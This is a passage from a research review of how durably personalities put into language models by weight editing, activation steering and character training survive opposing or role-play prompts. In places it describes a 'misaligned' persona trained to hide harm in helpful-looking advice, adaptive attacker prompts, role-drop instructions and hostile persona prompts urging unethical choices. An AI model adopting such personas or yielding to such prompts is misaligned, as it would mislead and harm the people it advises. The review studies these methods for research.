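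The benchmark also defines success more narrowly than its name suggests. An edit to the model's opinion of Coldplay should leave its opinions on other topics unchanged, so a trait that spread to the rest of its conversation would count as a fault.

Even without an opposing prompt, the weight edits did badly. On the Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion weights, MEND produced the intended trait in 29.8% of answers, slightly less than guessing would give. A plain instruction to express the trait produced it in 68.50% of answers. In-context knowledge editing (IKE), which puts examples of the desired behaviour in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged, reached 72.00%.

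### Pushing activations across a boundary

Ju and colleagues adapted PersonalityEdit to test how edits toward one of its three personalities hold up when the prompt calls for another. They compared MEND and IKE with their own method, which edits hidden states.

To build the edit, the researchers tell the model that it is an assistant with, say, an agreeable personality and ask for its opinion on a topic. They record each layer's activation at the last token of the prompt. The benchmark's 1,600 training topics and three traits give 4,800 labelled samples, and they use 70% of these to train one linear classifier per layer.

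For each trait, a layer's classifier has a weight vector w and a number b. Given an activation R, it computes the score wᵀR + b, which the sigmoid function σ converts into a probability. All the activations with the same score lie on a flat surface, and w is perpendicular to it, so the shortest way to raise the score is to move along w. To reach a chosen probability p of the target trait, the method adds

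Δ = [(σ⁻¹(p) − b − wᵀR) / ‖w‖] · (w / ‖w‖)

The first factor is the distance to move and the second is the direction. Suppose w has length 2, the current score is −3 and the chosen probability is 0.9. Since σ⁻¹(0.9) is about 2.2, the score has to rise by 5.2, and the activation moves 2.6 units along w.

For each token of the answer, the method works up through the layers and makes this shift wherever it is needed. The classifiers are very accurate. Ju and colleagues measured how much each layer's activations reduce uncertainty about the requested trait. From the 12th layer upwards in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the reduction is about 1.10, the maximum for three equally common traits (ln 3).

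These classifiers, though, detect the personality that the prompt requested. Pushing an activation across the boundary probably makes the model behave as if the prompt had asked for trait B instead of trait A. This is closer to replacing the instruction than to giving the model a character that persists despite it. The training prompts also name each trait in a single standard sentence, so the classifiers might mislabel activations from a detailed character, such as the hostile innkeeper.

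### Six conversions under an opposing prompt

The table shows the percentage of answers that the classifier assigned to the trait the edit targeted. N stands for neuroticism, A for agreeableness and E for extraversion. N→A means that the prompt asked for neuroticism while the edit targeted agreeableness.

| Model and method | N→A | N→E | A→N | A→E | E→N | E→A | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
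| Llama 2 7B Chat, IKE | 6.67 | 74.36 | 1.37 | 92.54 | 0.00 | 8.33 | 30.59 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, MEND | 0.00 | 96.97 | 0.00 | 93.94 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 31.82 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, hidden-state | 1.67 | 71.64 | 45.21 | 94.03 | 27.40 | 25.00 | 44.16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, IKE | 10.00 | 55.22 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, MEND | 1.67 | 7.46 | 1.37 | 71.64 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 13.69 |
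| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, hidden-state | 3.33 | 88.06 | 78.08 | 100.00 | 95.89 | 35.00 | 66.73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Base, IKE | 13.33 | 89.55 | 0.00 | 88.06 | 0.00 | 5.00 | 32.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Base, MEND | 0.00 | 92.54 | 0.00 | 86.78 | 0.00 | 1.33 | 30.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Base, hidden-state | 3.13 | 78.79 | 48.57 | 87.88 | 25.71 | 21.88 | 44.33 |

Almost all of MEND's 31.82% average on Llama 2 comes from the two conversions that aim at extraversion, so it does not mean that edits generally survive about a third of the time. If the classifier labelled every answer from a model extraverted, whatever the prompt or the edit, the model would score 100% on those two conversions and zero on the other four, for an average of 33.3%. MEND and IKE are both very close to that on Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 Base.

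The adjective ratings support the same conclusion. When the prompt asked Llama 2 for neuroticism and MEND edited it toward extraversion, the classifier counted 96.97% of answers as successes, but GPT-4's rating for extraversion changed by 0.00. Hidden-state editing raised that rating by 2.96 in the same conversion. Because the scale ends at 5, the unedited answers must have averaged 2.04 or less, assuming both methods started from the same answers. MEND's answers therefore also averaged about 2 at most, which on GPT-4's scale means a "moderately inaccurate" match to the extraverted adjectives.

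The most likely explanation is that the classifier labels bland or damaged text "extraversion" by default. MEND did damage Llama 2, lowering its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 46.49% to about 40%. Ju and colleagues could test this explanation by reporting which labels the classifier gave the failed answers. If it also labelled answers as extraverted after MEND's edits towards agreeableness, the target of the edit made no difference. They also don't report the unedited model's success rate, so readers can't compute a preservation ratio from these figures.

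MEND's poor result is also weak evidence that weight edits fail under role-play. Its accuracy on Llama 2 was no better than guessing in the earlier test by Mao and colleagues, which used no opposing prompt, so there was little or no effect for such a prompt to remove. By contrast, IKE scored 72.00% in their test and 30.59% in this one, so an instruction to adopt another personality seems to have overridden the examples almost completely. The two papers' test sets and classifiers may differ somewhat, but hardly enough to explain a 41-point gap.

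Of the three methods, only hidden-state editing had a convincing effect. Across the four conversions that don't aim at extraversion, it averaged about 25% on both Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 Base and about 53% on Llama 3.1 Instruct, while IKE and MEND stayed below 5% on every model. Hidden-state editing also raised the adjective rating in all six conversions on all three models.

Its very high scores for converting agreeableness to extraversion are less impressive. On Llama 2 it succeeded 94.03% of the time but raised the rating by only 0.15. In the example Ju and colleagues give, the "agreeable" answer about the Venetian island of Murano is already enthusiastic about its breathtaking craftsmanship, and the edited answer is mainly more excited. They write that only their method performs well in this conversion, but IKE and MEND score 87% or more in their table on Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 Base. They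 may have meant the conversion from agreeableness to neuroticism, where the other methods score almost nothing.

No method worked well when the prompt asked for neuroticism and the edit aimed for agreeableness. Hidden-state editing succeeded 1.67%, 3.33% and 3.13% of the time on the three models, although it raised the agreeableness rating given by GPT-4 by 1.28 to 1.97 points. In the printed example, the edited model calls Murano lovely and praises the glassmakers, but it still stammers, fidgets and smiles nervously. The edit changed the opinion but left much of the requested persona in the way the model expresses it, and the classifier counts such a mixture as a complete failure.

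Ju and colleagues say neuroticism is hard to convert to agreeableness because the two traits' activations lie far apart in the middle layers, with extraversion between them. That can't be the whole explanation, since the distance is the same in both directions and the reverse conversion succeeded 78.08% of the time on Llama 3.1 Instruct. The classifier may also label text as agreeable too rarely. Mao and colleagues found that it seldom assigned that trait to unedited models' opinions, and conversions from extraversion to agreeableness also scored low.

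These percentages seem to come from small samples. Ju and colleagues describe 200 test topics for each of the six conversions, but a rate of 1.67% is impossible with 200 answers, since each answer would count for 0.5%. All the hidden-state figures for Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 Instruct fit samples of 60 answers when the target trait is agreeableness, 67 for extraversion and 73 for neuroticism. These add up to 200, so each topic probably had a single target trait. The figures for Llama 3.1 Base fit samples of 32, 33 and 35. If so, 1.67% is one answer in 60, 3.13% is one in 32, and a difference of a few points between two methods is too small to be meaningful.

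#### An uneven contest

The three methods have unequal opportunities to counteract the persona prompt. MEND changes feed-forward weights in the last three layers once, before the answer begins. IKE adds 16 examples to the context, where they compete with the persona instructions. Hidden-state editing adjusts the activations throughout the answer. If the persona prompt shifts them back towards neuroticism, the method corrects them again at the next token, and the correction is larger when they are further from the target.

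So the comparison doesn't show that activations are a better place than weights to store a personality. A fairer test would shift the activations only at the first token of the answer, or would start from a weight edit shown to work when no prompt opposes it. The constant correction also slows the model down. Llama 3.1 Instruct took 0.56 minutes per answer on average, compared with 0.19 without the edit.

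### Recovery while the steering continues

Steering a model at every token doesn't always control the whole answer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) found that a model sometimes stops midway, writes that it has made a mistake and returns to the question while the steering is still active, which they call endogenous steering resistance. Their experiments steered the model off topic and did not try to change its personality.

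They gave five models 38 requests to explain something, such as how to calculate a probability. They took steering directions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into a large number of features, many of which are interpretable. For each response, they picked a feature unrelated to the request and added it to the activations at every generated token. They set each feature's strength so that the model's first attempts would average about 30 out of 100 for answering the request. Claude 4.5 Haiku then looked for places where the model said it was starting over, and scored each attempt.

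In one case, McKenzie and colleagues steered Llama 3.3 70B towards a feature for body positions while asking it about probability. The model began with standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a proper explanation. The score rose from 0 to 75. It didn't reach 100 because the second attempt included an irrelevant reference to Snell's law, from optics. They attribute that reference to the steering, which was still active.

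Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of steered answers and improved in about half of those, so it recovered in 3.8% of steered answers. The four smaller models, with 2 to 27 billion weights, all stayed below 1%. There were no restarts in 7,892 trials without steering. These figures count only restarts that the model stated, so they miss cases where a model returned to the question without saying so. The comparison also can't separate the effect of size from that of other differences between the models.

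The restart seems to come mostly from the model reading its own off-topic text. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered model an off-topic opening to continue, it corrected itself 7% to 13.5% of the time, and about 95% of those corrections succeeded. Once back on topic, a model could simply be continuing the relevant text it has just written. To test this, the researchers gave the steered model an on-topic opening of the same length. Compared with a baseline with no opening, text after a natural correction improved 2.1 times as much as text after the supplied opening. They estimate that recent on-topic text accounts for roughly half of the recovery.

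They also looked for a cause inside the model and identified 26 features whose activity differs between answers that match their question and answers that don't. Setting these features to zero cut the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%. Instructing the model to stop and get back on track whenever it drifted raised the rate from 3.8% to 14.8%.

Given that last result, a user who wants the innkeeper might be able to counter a personality edit by telling the model to correct itself whenever it slips out of character. Nobody has shown this, and the model may have less to notice, because a neurotic answer to a question about Murano is still on topic. Spoken recovery probably had little influence on the results of Ju and colleagues, because Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which they also used, was one of the models below 1%. It could matter more for the same edit in a larger model.

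### Edits to what the model says about itself

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025) use a different method, PALETTE, to put a personality into the weights in *Personality Editing for Language Models through Relevant Knowledge Editing* (also titled *Personality Editing for Language Models through Adjusting Self-Referential Queries*). They use the word "I" as the subject that ROME needs. In a typical edit, a question about whether emotion or factual argument is more persuasive is followed by the start of a reply, "I usually feel more persuaded by". If the model would continue with "emotionally", the edit makes it continue with "factual".

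The questions imitate the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, a questionnaire that sorts people by four either/or preferences, such as thinking or feeling. Hwang and colleagues chose it over the Big Five because each preference has two clear poles. They made 12 such edits for each pole in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, using either MEMIT or r-ROME, a more stable version of ROME. The 12 edits took about 27 seconds on Qwen.

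They then tested ordinary conversation. The models replied to remarks from EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of emotional exchanges, and GPT-4o judged which pole each reply expressed. This is a better test than a questionnaire because the remarks don't resemble the edited statements. With r-ROME, the share of Qwen's replies that expressed thinking rose from 0.365 to 0.620. The edited model never uses the word "I" in the printed sample reply, which is about relaxing in front of the television. This suggests the edit can affect more than the model's statements about itself. On Mistral, the share rose only from 0.381 to 0.444. MEMIT generally had smaller effects, and using 16 statements instead of 12 slightly weakened the edit.

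The personality prompts in PALETTE's main results request the same trait as the edit, so they don't test whether the edit survives a conflicting prompt. On Qwen, a prompt asking for logical and objective replies lowered the unedited model's share of thinking replies to 0.305, while the edited model with the same prompt reached 0.665. On Mistral, the larger model, the prompt alone raised the share to 0.585, and adding the edit brought it only to 0.591, so a user could get nearly the whole effect for that trait by asking for it.

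A separate experiment on Qwen does use opposing prompts, but its robustness score doesn't measure whether the edit survives. If p is the share of replies that express the target trait, the score is

R = 1 / |p − 0.5|

The score is highest when the replies are evenly split between the two poles. An edited model that kept its trait in every reply (p = 1) and one that followed the prompt every time (p = 0) would both score 2, the lowest possible value. The highest score that Hwang and colleagues report for an edited model, 24.39, means that p was about 0.46 or 0.54. An even split may be a sensible goal for removing a bias, but the score barely measures durability.

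In their other, more useful comparison, they gave the edited and unedited models the same opposing prompt and asked GPT-4o which reply better expressed the personality the prompt requested. GPT-4o chose the edited model's reply 6% to 39% of the time, depending on the trait. The rate should be near 50% if the edit had no effect under the prompt, so the edited models played the opposite character less convincingly.

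Hwang and colleagues conclude that the edited personality generally persists under such prompts, but the edit may instead have made the model worse at adopting any persona. Two of the edits give some reason to suspect this. Without a persona prompt, GPT-4o chose the replies of the model edited towards perceiving (a flexible, spontaneous style) over the unedited model's in only 46% of comparisons, and those of the model edited towards judging, its opposite, in 51%. By that measure the edits had no apparent effect, although the share of replies expressing judging had risen from 0.508 to 0.634. Yet the win rates for this pair under opposing prompts were only 23% and 16%.

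The judge was also told to compare the overall quality of the two replies, so a general decline in quality could lower the win rate too. This is less likely because most of the edited models kept their ratings for naturalness and coherence, although the naturalness rating of the model edited towards perceiving fell from 4.08 to 3.64 out of 5. Prompting for a persona unrelated to the edit would help separate the explanations. If the model edited towards thinking played a shy or talkative character as well as the unedited model did, and failed only at a warm and sentimental one, the trait would be the likely cause.

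## Character training, steering and system prompts when the model is told to drop its character

Hwang and colleagues put a personality into a model's weights with a dozen small edits. Character training instead trains the model on thousands of examples, which is closer to how AI companies give an assistant its manner. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open version of the method in *Open Character Training* and compared it with system prompts and activation steering. In their first robustness test, the user tells the model to stop acting but doesn't give it another character to play.

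### How the persona gets into the weights

The pipeline starts from a constitution, a hand-written list of about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". Maiya and colleagues wrote 11 constitutions. Most describe a manner (sarcastic, remorseful, nonchalant, poetic), but three are more about values. The "flourishing" persona tells hard truths and puts humanity's welfare first, the "loving" one cares about all living beings, and the "misaligned" one hides harm in advice that looks helpful. They trained each persona into instruction-tuned releases of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, so the training had to displace an existing assistant character.

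In the first training stage, distillation, a stronger model called GLM 4.5 Air reads the constitution in its system prompt and answers a set of prompts in character. The small model answers the same prompts without the constitution. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains the small model to favour the teacher's answer, y⁺, over its own, y⁻. For a prompt x, the loss is

−log σ(β[log(π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x))])

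where π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ the probability under the original model, σ the sigmoid function and β a constant, here 0.1. The loss falls as the in-character answer becomes more likely relative to the plain one. (Maiya and colleagues add two smaller terms, for stability and generalisation.) The training examples leave out the system prompt, so the model learns to answer in character when nothing asks it to. The rejected answers are all in the model's old voice, so this stage also pushes directly against the generic assistant style.

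In the second stage, introspection, the distilled model generates text about itself. It answers ten prompts 1,000 times each, writing, for example, a letter to its earlier self or a Wikipedia-style biography. In one biography, the Llama model trained to be nonchalant expands its name to "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". Two copies of the model also hold 2,000 ten-turn conversations with each other. Training ends with one pass of supervised fine-tuning on all 12,000 transcripts. Both stages use LoRA.

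### Eight ways of saying "stop acting"

For the first test, Maiya and colleagues collected answers from every model and persona to 500 prompts from a dataset they had not used in training. They then repeated the prompts with one of eight instructions added to the end of each. One instruction tells the model to ignore any notion of role-play and respond in a way true to its "real identity". Another reads "Try VERY HARD to respond NEUTRALLY, without adopting any particular style."

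The prompted models had the constitution in their system prompt. For the steered models, the researchers made a steering vector for each persona from in-character and ordinary answers to "please talk about anything", and added it to roughly the middle three quarters of the layers. The comparison did not include any locate-and-edit method, such as the one Hwang and colleagues used.

To find out whether a persona had survived, they trained a small text classifier to name which of the 11 personas had produced an answer. They scored it by F1, which combines precision P (the share of answers labelled sarcastic that came from the sarcastic model) and recall R (the share of the sarcastic model's answers that got that label):

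F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The classifier has no label for a plain assistant, so it must assign even neutral answers to a persona. A similar problem made the success rates in Ju and colleagues' experiments hard to interpret, but averaging F1 over personas largely avoids it. If the classifier labeled every text sarcastic, F1 would be about 0.17 for sarcasm and zero for the other ten personas, so the average would be below 0.02.

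Characters set by system prompts held up worst, and instructions to drop the character often returned those models to ordinary helpful-assistant answers. Steering did much better on Llama and Gemma but poorly on Qwen. Fine-tuning had the highest average score across the three models, and the full training method did better than distillation alone. The Qwen result lowers steering's average, so steering may have come fairly close to fine-tuning on Llama and Gemma.

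The trouble with Qwen may come partly from the model itself. Lambert (2025), in *Opening the black box of character training*, describes Qwen's built-in personality as more rigid and harder to train out than Llama's or Gemma's. He is a co-author of the study, so his impression is informed but isn't independent evidence. The steering may also have been badly tuned. Maiya and colleagues set its strength by hand, at 0.7 for Llama, 4.0 for Qwen and 525 for Gemma, until the answers looked similar. They count the need for this tuning against steering, which is a fair practical complaint, but without a systematic search over strengths and layers, nobody knows how well steering would have worked on Qwen.

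#### Obeying the instruction while staying in character

The eight instructions differ in what they require. If training has made sarcasm a model's ordinary manner, a sarcastic answer follows the instruction "Only respond in a way that feels most like you", which doesn't require neutrality. This is close to what Maiya and colleagues set out to test. They compare role-play to an actor's performance on stage, and predict that a trait learned at greater "depth" will change how the assistant behaves offstage.

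When a system prompt has assigned the model's character as a role and the user tells it to drop that role, a model that returns to its usual manner is correctly following the most recent instruction. The result shows that a prompted persona is easy to remove, but it is a poor test of whether the model could have maintained one. A system prompt that told the model to stay in character whatever the user said would have been a stronger baseline for character training. Steering, by contrast, has an advantage in this test because the vector stays active throughout the answer whatever the user writes, as in hidden-state editing under conflicting prompts.

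Other instructions request a particular style, such as that of a "helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant". A model that stays sarcastic has then ignored a reasonable request. For most of these personas, the best result would be a high score on the identity instructions and a low score on the style instructions. Maiya and colleagues average over all eight instructions, so their score does not separate a changed default from an inability to adopt another tone. For the flourishing persona, a developer might want high scores on both kinds of instruction, at least where its values are concerned, but the classifier mostly detects style. A model could keep the persona's gentle phrasing and give up its ethics, or the reverse.

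Eight fixed sentences are also a mild attack. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) uses a harsher attack to test PACE, a method that trains Llama 3.1 8B not to express a persona even when the prompt requests it. An attacker model rewrites each request five times, using the earlier replies, and the researchers keep the attempt that brings out the persona most strongly. Under this attack, PACE's suppression score fell from 99.5 to 75.5 for sycophancy but stayed at 100 for impoliteness. Removing a persona is a different task from instilling one, but these results suggest that character-trained models might also do worse against an attacker that adapts, and that some personas might hold up much better than others.

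### When the first answer comes from the old model

In the second test, the original model answers a prompt in its ordinary voice. The user then writes "Tell me more", and a trained model produces the next answer. The trained model could continue in the voice of the earlier answer, although nobody asks it to drop its persona. Xie and colleagues had tested edited facts in a similar way, by putting the old answer in the prompt.

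The table gives the F1 scores for this second answer. The last row comes from a replication, *Character trained models can struggle to generalise*, which ran the released models and classifiers on 300 plain prompts with no earlier answer.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second answer, distillation only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Second answer, full method | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
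| Plain prompt, full method (replication) | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.91 |

The replication mistakenly presents its scores as a reproduction of the second-answer scores. It ran an easier test, with no earlier answer in the old voice, but its scores still provide a useful baseline. The fully trained models were about as recognisable after an answer in the old voice as without one, so their preservation ratio on this test is close to 1. This comparison is approximate because the replication left out the misaligned persona. There is no such baseline here for the distilled models, so Qwen's 0.66 could mean that the earlier answer weakened the persona or that distillation had not instilled it well to begin with.

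Maiya and colleagues did not run this test on prompted or steered models. The results therefore support adding the introspection stage to distillation, but do not show how training with or without that stage would compare with steering.

#### Why writing about itself might help

They tentatively suggest that by describing itself, the model learns details of the character that the constitution never mentioned. For example, the nonchalant Llama's biography of itself lists eight "guiding principles" in its own words. Varied documents have a similar benefit in synthetic document fine-tuning. Self-description could be especially useful against an instruction to be "true to your real identity", because it trains the model on what that identity is supposed to be.

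The gap could also have more mundane explanations. The second stage adds about 8 million tokens of training to the roughly 6 million of the first, so the fully trained models have had more practice. Every distillation example is also a single prompt and answer, whereas the self-conversations last ten turns. The distilled models therefore had no training in staying in character beyond the first reply, which is what the second test measures. A good control would train the distilled model on the same number of tokens of ten-turn, in-character conversations about everyday topics such as cooking. If that closed the gap, introspection would not be needed to explain it.

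Nobody seems to have separated these effects. *A list of research directions in character training* still treats the relative importance of self-reflection and self-conversation as an open question, and Maiya and colleagues propose varying the amount, diversity and source of the data.

### Whether the persona becomes the default

A model could resist eight instructions to drop its persona and still be playing a role. Maiya and colleagues have a second source of evidence that the model's default character has changed. They give the model two traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and tell it to adopt one without revealing which. A judge model then guesses from the answer which trait it chose. Over 25,000 answers, each of about 150 traits earns an Elo rating, which rises and falls as a chess player's does with wins and losses.

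Training with the loving constitution raised gentle traits and lowered opposing ones such as arrogance, even though the constitution describes only desired behaviour. It also made the three models more alike, raising the average rank correlation between their trait ratings from 0.44 to 0.87. These ratings are better evidence than a questionnaire because the model has to show the trait in its answer to an ordinary request.

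However, the test does not quite measure preference. Suppose a model trained to be loving writes gently whatever traits the system prompt offers. Whenever one of the two traits is close to gentleness, the judge will record it as the model's choice, although the model may not have chosen anything. This hardly matters for durability, since a manner that appears regardless of the options is a default in the ordinary sense. But the test cannot distinguish a model that prefers its persona from one that has lost the ability to leave it.

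The default character may be harder to change in a larger model. The blogger mo, in *Open Character Training*, a post that shares the paper's title, trained a sycophantic persona into Llama models with 8 and 70 billion weights. The larger model kept more of its original trait ranking, with a correlation of 0.7 between the rankings before and after training, compared with 0.42 for the smaller one. When a user said they believed the Earth was flat, the larger model praised the user but corrected the claim, while the smaller one agreed. The rankings are noisy because they come from 2,000 comparisons among 144 traits, or about 28 per trait, and they cover a single persona. All the models in the original paper had 8 billion weights or fewer.

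#### Out of the chat window

The replication also tested the personas outside ordinary chat, by putting the same models in a simulated office task with a long system prompt and tools and running the classifier on the emails they sent. For the fully trained models, F1 fell from 0.86–0.94 to 0.29–0.55. Models trained only by distillation scored 0.18–0.26, and the untrained models scored near chance.

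The task setting probably caused most of the loss. The classifier was trained on chat answers, so it may be bad at classifying emails, but this is unlikely to be the main cause. In a follow-up experiment, the model drafted an email without the tools and task instructions, and the persona was much easier to recognise.

The persona faded far more here than in the second-answer test, even though nobody had told these models to drop their character. Some of this may be good judgement, since a sarcastic assistant probably shouldn't be sarcastic in an email to a client. But no constitution limits the loving and poetic personas to chat, and their training examples were nearly all conversations. "Default" here means the default in conversation, and a developer who wants a value to guide an assistant's work would need to test it on that work.

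### Coherence and exaggeration

Steering sometimes exaggerated the persona, which could have raised its score because exaggerated personas are easier for a classifier to detect. When asked whether vaccines are a way for doctors to make money, the steered sarcastic Llama produced a stream of capitals and hyphenated insults that barely formed sentences. The character-trained Llama congratulated the user on "another brilliant observation from the depths of internet research".

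Maiya and colleagues had a judge model compare pairs of answers to the original 500 prompts and choose the more coherent one, taking the intended traits into account. These are the shares of comparisons that the character-trained model won, with standard errors, in per cent:

| Compared with | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 89.2 ± 4.2 | 93.4 ± 4.4 | 56.5 ± 6.2 |
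| Steering | 78.4 ± 5.2 | 94.4 ± 2.4 | 82.1 ± 6.8 |
| Distillation only | 77.0 ± 4.1 | 75.4 ± 3.4 | 87.9 ± 3.1 |

Steering is more likely than character training to have gained from exaggeration on the robustness test, so exaggeration does not explain why training won. Some of steering's good results on Llama and Gemma may reflect overacting that was easy to classify. On Qwen, steering did badly on both measures. That makes it less likely that the vector was merely too weak, because a weak vector should leave the text coherent, though the judge may also have marked down answers that lacked the trait. On Gemma, a plain system prompt did about as well as training, since 56.5% is only about one standard error from an even split.

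The win rates probably overstate the typical difference. The researchers kept only the judgements that stayed the same when they swapped the order of the two answers, which removes many close pairs. The judge, GLM 4.5 Air, had also written the answers used as the training target, so it may favour text that resembles its own. The researchers acknowledge that using a model as the judge may be circular. But such a bias would not easily explain the win over distillation alone, because the distilled models had also imitated GLM.

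Some of the difference in coherence between the prompted and trained Llama could also come from a better teacher rather than from storing the persona in the weights. The prompted Llama plays the persona as well as an 8-billion-weight model can, whereas the trained Llama has learned from GLM's stronger performance. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) uses a training method that would remove this problem, because the teacher and student are the same base model. The teacher has the constitution in its system prompt and the trained LoRA matrices switched off, while the student never gets a system prompt. Running the eight instructions on such a pair would compare a prompted and a trained version of the same performance.

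Training can also damage a model in ways that a coherence judge misses. On five standard benchmarks, Maiya and colleagues report notable declines only for the misaligned persona, whose score on the knowledge test MMLU fell from 67.4% to 53.9% on Llama. They suggest this may be by design, because its constitution calls for misleading answers. But their figures also show a decline that is unwelcome in a persona meant to tell hard truths. Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell from 54.7% to 47.9% with the flourishing persona and 47.4% with the loving one, with standard errors near 1.2 points.

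### Further training of the released models

*Teaching AI to Embody Characters*, a looser replication on Llama 3.1 8B with five new personas, found that jailbreak-style prompts broke the character 35% of the time after training, down from 65% before. It ran the stages in a different order and did not test steering, so it supports only the claim that training helps against adversarial prompts.

None of these tests trains the model again after the persona is in place. *Context Awareness* does, fine-tuning the released Qwen and Llama models on harmful material such as bad medical advice. All 11 Qwen persona models gave severely misaligned answers to unrelated questions less often than a Qwen model without character training, which gave them 7.0% of the time. On Llama, the sarcastic persona made such answers far more common. But the experiment measured misalignment, not whether the models kept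 their personas, so it doesn't show how much of a trained character survives further fine-tuning.

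## Trained personality and moral traits under opposing instructions and role-play

Maiya and colleagues relied mostly on the style of a model's answers to judge whether its trained persona had survived. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Just Style*, instead measured the decisions models made after being trained towards one personality and then prompted to adopt the opposite one.

### Decisions under the opposite instruction

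The two personalities are Thinking and Feeling, a pair that Hwang and colleagues also used. Liu and colleagues trained four instruction-tuned models with 3 to 8 billion weights on 12,159 pairs of responses, each with one Thinking response and one Feeling response. They used DPO with LoRA, as in character training, and marked the response that matched the intended personality as preferred. For the opposing prompt, they put a short instruction before each input, telling Thinking models to decide by empathy and personal values and Feeling models to decide by logic and consistency.

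There are 18 versions of the tasks. Some involve interpreting text, such as deciding whether an indirect reply means yes. Others call for a single decision, such as choosing between two lotteries, or a move in an exchange, such as haggling over a price. For each task, the researchers follow the share p of one particular answer and calculate two shifts from the unmodified base model:

Δ_D = p(trained) − p(base)

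Δ_C = p(trained, with opposing prompt) − p(base)

Each comparison covers one task, model and trained personality. It counts as reversed if the two shifts have opposite signs, and as retained otherwise. Of 138 comparisons, 102 (73.9%) were retained and 36 (26.1%) were reversed.

A result can count as "retained" even when the instruction undid most of the training's effect. In the machine-selection task, the model sees one past result from machine A and three from machine B, then picks one to play. The base Llama 3.2 3B picked the machine with fewer results 74.3% of the time, and Feeling training cut this to 31.3%. When the prompt asked for Thinking, the trained model picked it 66.3% of the time, which counts as retained because it is still below 74.3%. With the same prompt, the base model picked it 78.6% of the time, 12.3 percentage points more than the trained model. Without the prompt, the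 gap was 43.0 points, so the preservation ratio, adjusted for the prompt's own effect, is 12.3/43.0, or about 0.28.

"Reversed" can also be misleading. In Choices13k, a set of lottery choices, Feeling training raised the same model's share of riskier choices from 54.5% to 69.7%, and the Thinking prompt lowered it to 24.4%. But the prompt alone lowered the base model's share to 22.9%, slightly below the trained model's, so the prompt outweighed the effect of training without reversing it. The two prompts weren't opposites on this task, since the Feeling prompt also lowered the base model's share, to 23.0%.

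Both labels compare a prompted model with an unprompted one, which mixes the effect of the prompt with that of the training. The last column of this table gives the adjusted preservation ratio instead. The other figures are percentages.

| Task, model and training | Base | Trained | Base with prompt | Trained with prompt | Label | Adjusted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines, Llama 3.2 3B, Feeling | 74.33 | 31.30 | 78.56 | 66.30 | Retained | 0.28 |
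| Lotteries, Llama 3.2 3B, Feeling | 54.48 | 69.73 | 22.90 | 24.38 | Reversed | 0.10 |
| Lotteries, Llama 3.2 3B, Thinking | 54.48 | 50.68 | 22.96 | 22.96 | Retained | 0.00 |
| Lotteries, Llama 3.1 8B, Feeling | 48.53 | 69.78 | 29.65 | 46.03 | Reversed | 0.77 |

The shift in the third row is classed as "retained" although none of it remained, and the shift in the fourth row is classed as "reversed" although about three quarters of it survived. In a bargaining task, the Feeling-trained Qwen2.5 3B with a Thinking prompt broke off negotiations 84.1% of the time, compared with 4.3% for the base model with the same prompt. This is still classed as "reversed" because the base model without a prompt broke off slightly more often, at 85.2%.

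A recount of the published results against a base model with the same prompt shows that in 28 of the 36 reversals, the trained model still differs from the base in the direction of its training. However, 26 of the 102 retained cases have a shift of exactly zero, which Liu and colleagues count as retained by convention. In 24 of those, training had not changed the choice. Among the 114 comparisons where training had changed the choice, about four in five still show a difference in the trained direction. Many of these differences are only a point or two, though, and the researchers ran no significance test on the retention rate. Several tasks are also variants of the same bargaining or stock-trading data, so there are fewer than 138 independent results.

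In both worked examples, the machine and lottery tasks, Feeling training moved all four models towards option B and Thinking training moved them all towards option A. Some of the apparent personality could therefore be a preference for a letter, which swapping the labels would reveal. A letter preference is unlikely to explain everything, because Feeling training also changed behaviour in a film-recommendation task where the model can accept a suggestion, reject it or ask for more information. It raised the share of further questions from 21.0% to 74.8% on Llama 3.2 3B. With the Thinking prompt, the trained model still asked 56.3% of the time and the base model 10.1%, so the effect of training was about 0.86 times as large as without that prompt.

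A personality questionnaire would not have shown any of this. The same Feeling-trained Llama gave Feeling answers to 82.6% of 46 items without the Thinking prompt and 10.9% with it. The base model gave 8.7% with that prompt, a difference of one item. On Qwen2.5 7B, the trained and base models scored the same with the prompt.

### Moral training against hostile personas

The opposing prompts in that study are mild. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (Singh, 2026) uses five kinds of persona prompts written to make a model act unethically: a pragmatist who puts outcomes before principles, a claimed expert, a fictional character, an argument that inverts ordinary morality, and a direct order to set ethics aside. Each goes into the system message, where it should have the most influence.

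The moral training used a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or betray the other. The model was rewarded for its payoff in the game plus, in one version, morally good moves or, in another, the moral reasoning it wrote, as scored by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Singh then tested the models on written dilemmas about topics such as corruption and whistleblowing. Each dilemma offers four actions, rated from 0 to 1 for harm, deception, manipulation, selfishness and unfairness, and a lower average is more ethical.

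The main experiment used Gemma 2 27B, 205 dilemmas and five random seeds. In most training conditions, a quarter of the episodes included a persona prompt, but Singh used the named fictional characters only in the test. Two control models received random rewards.

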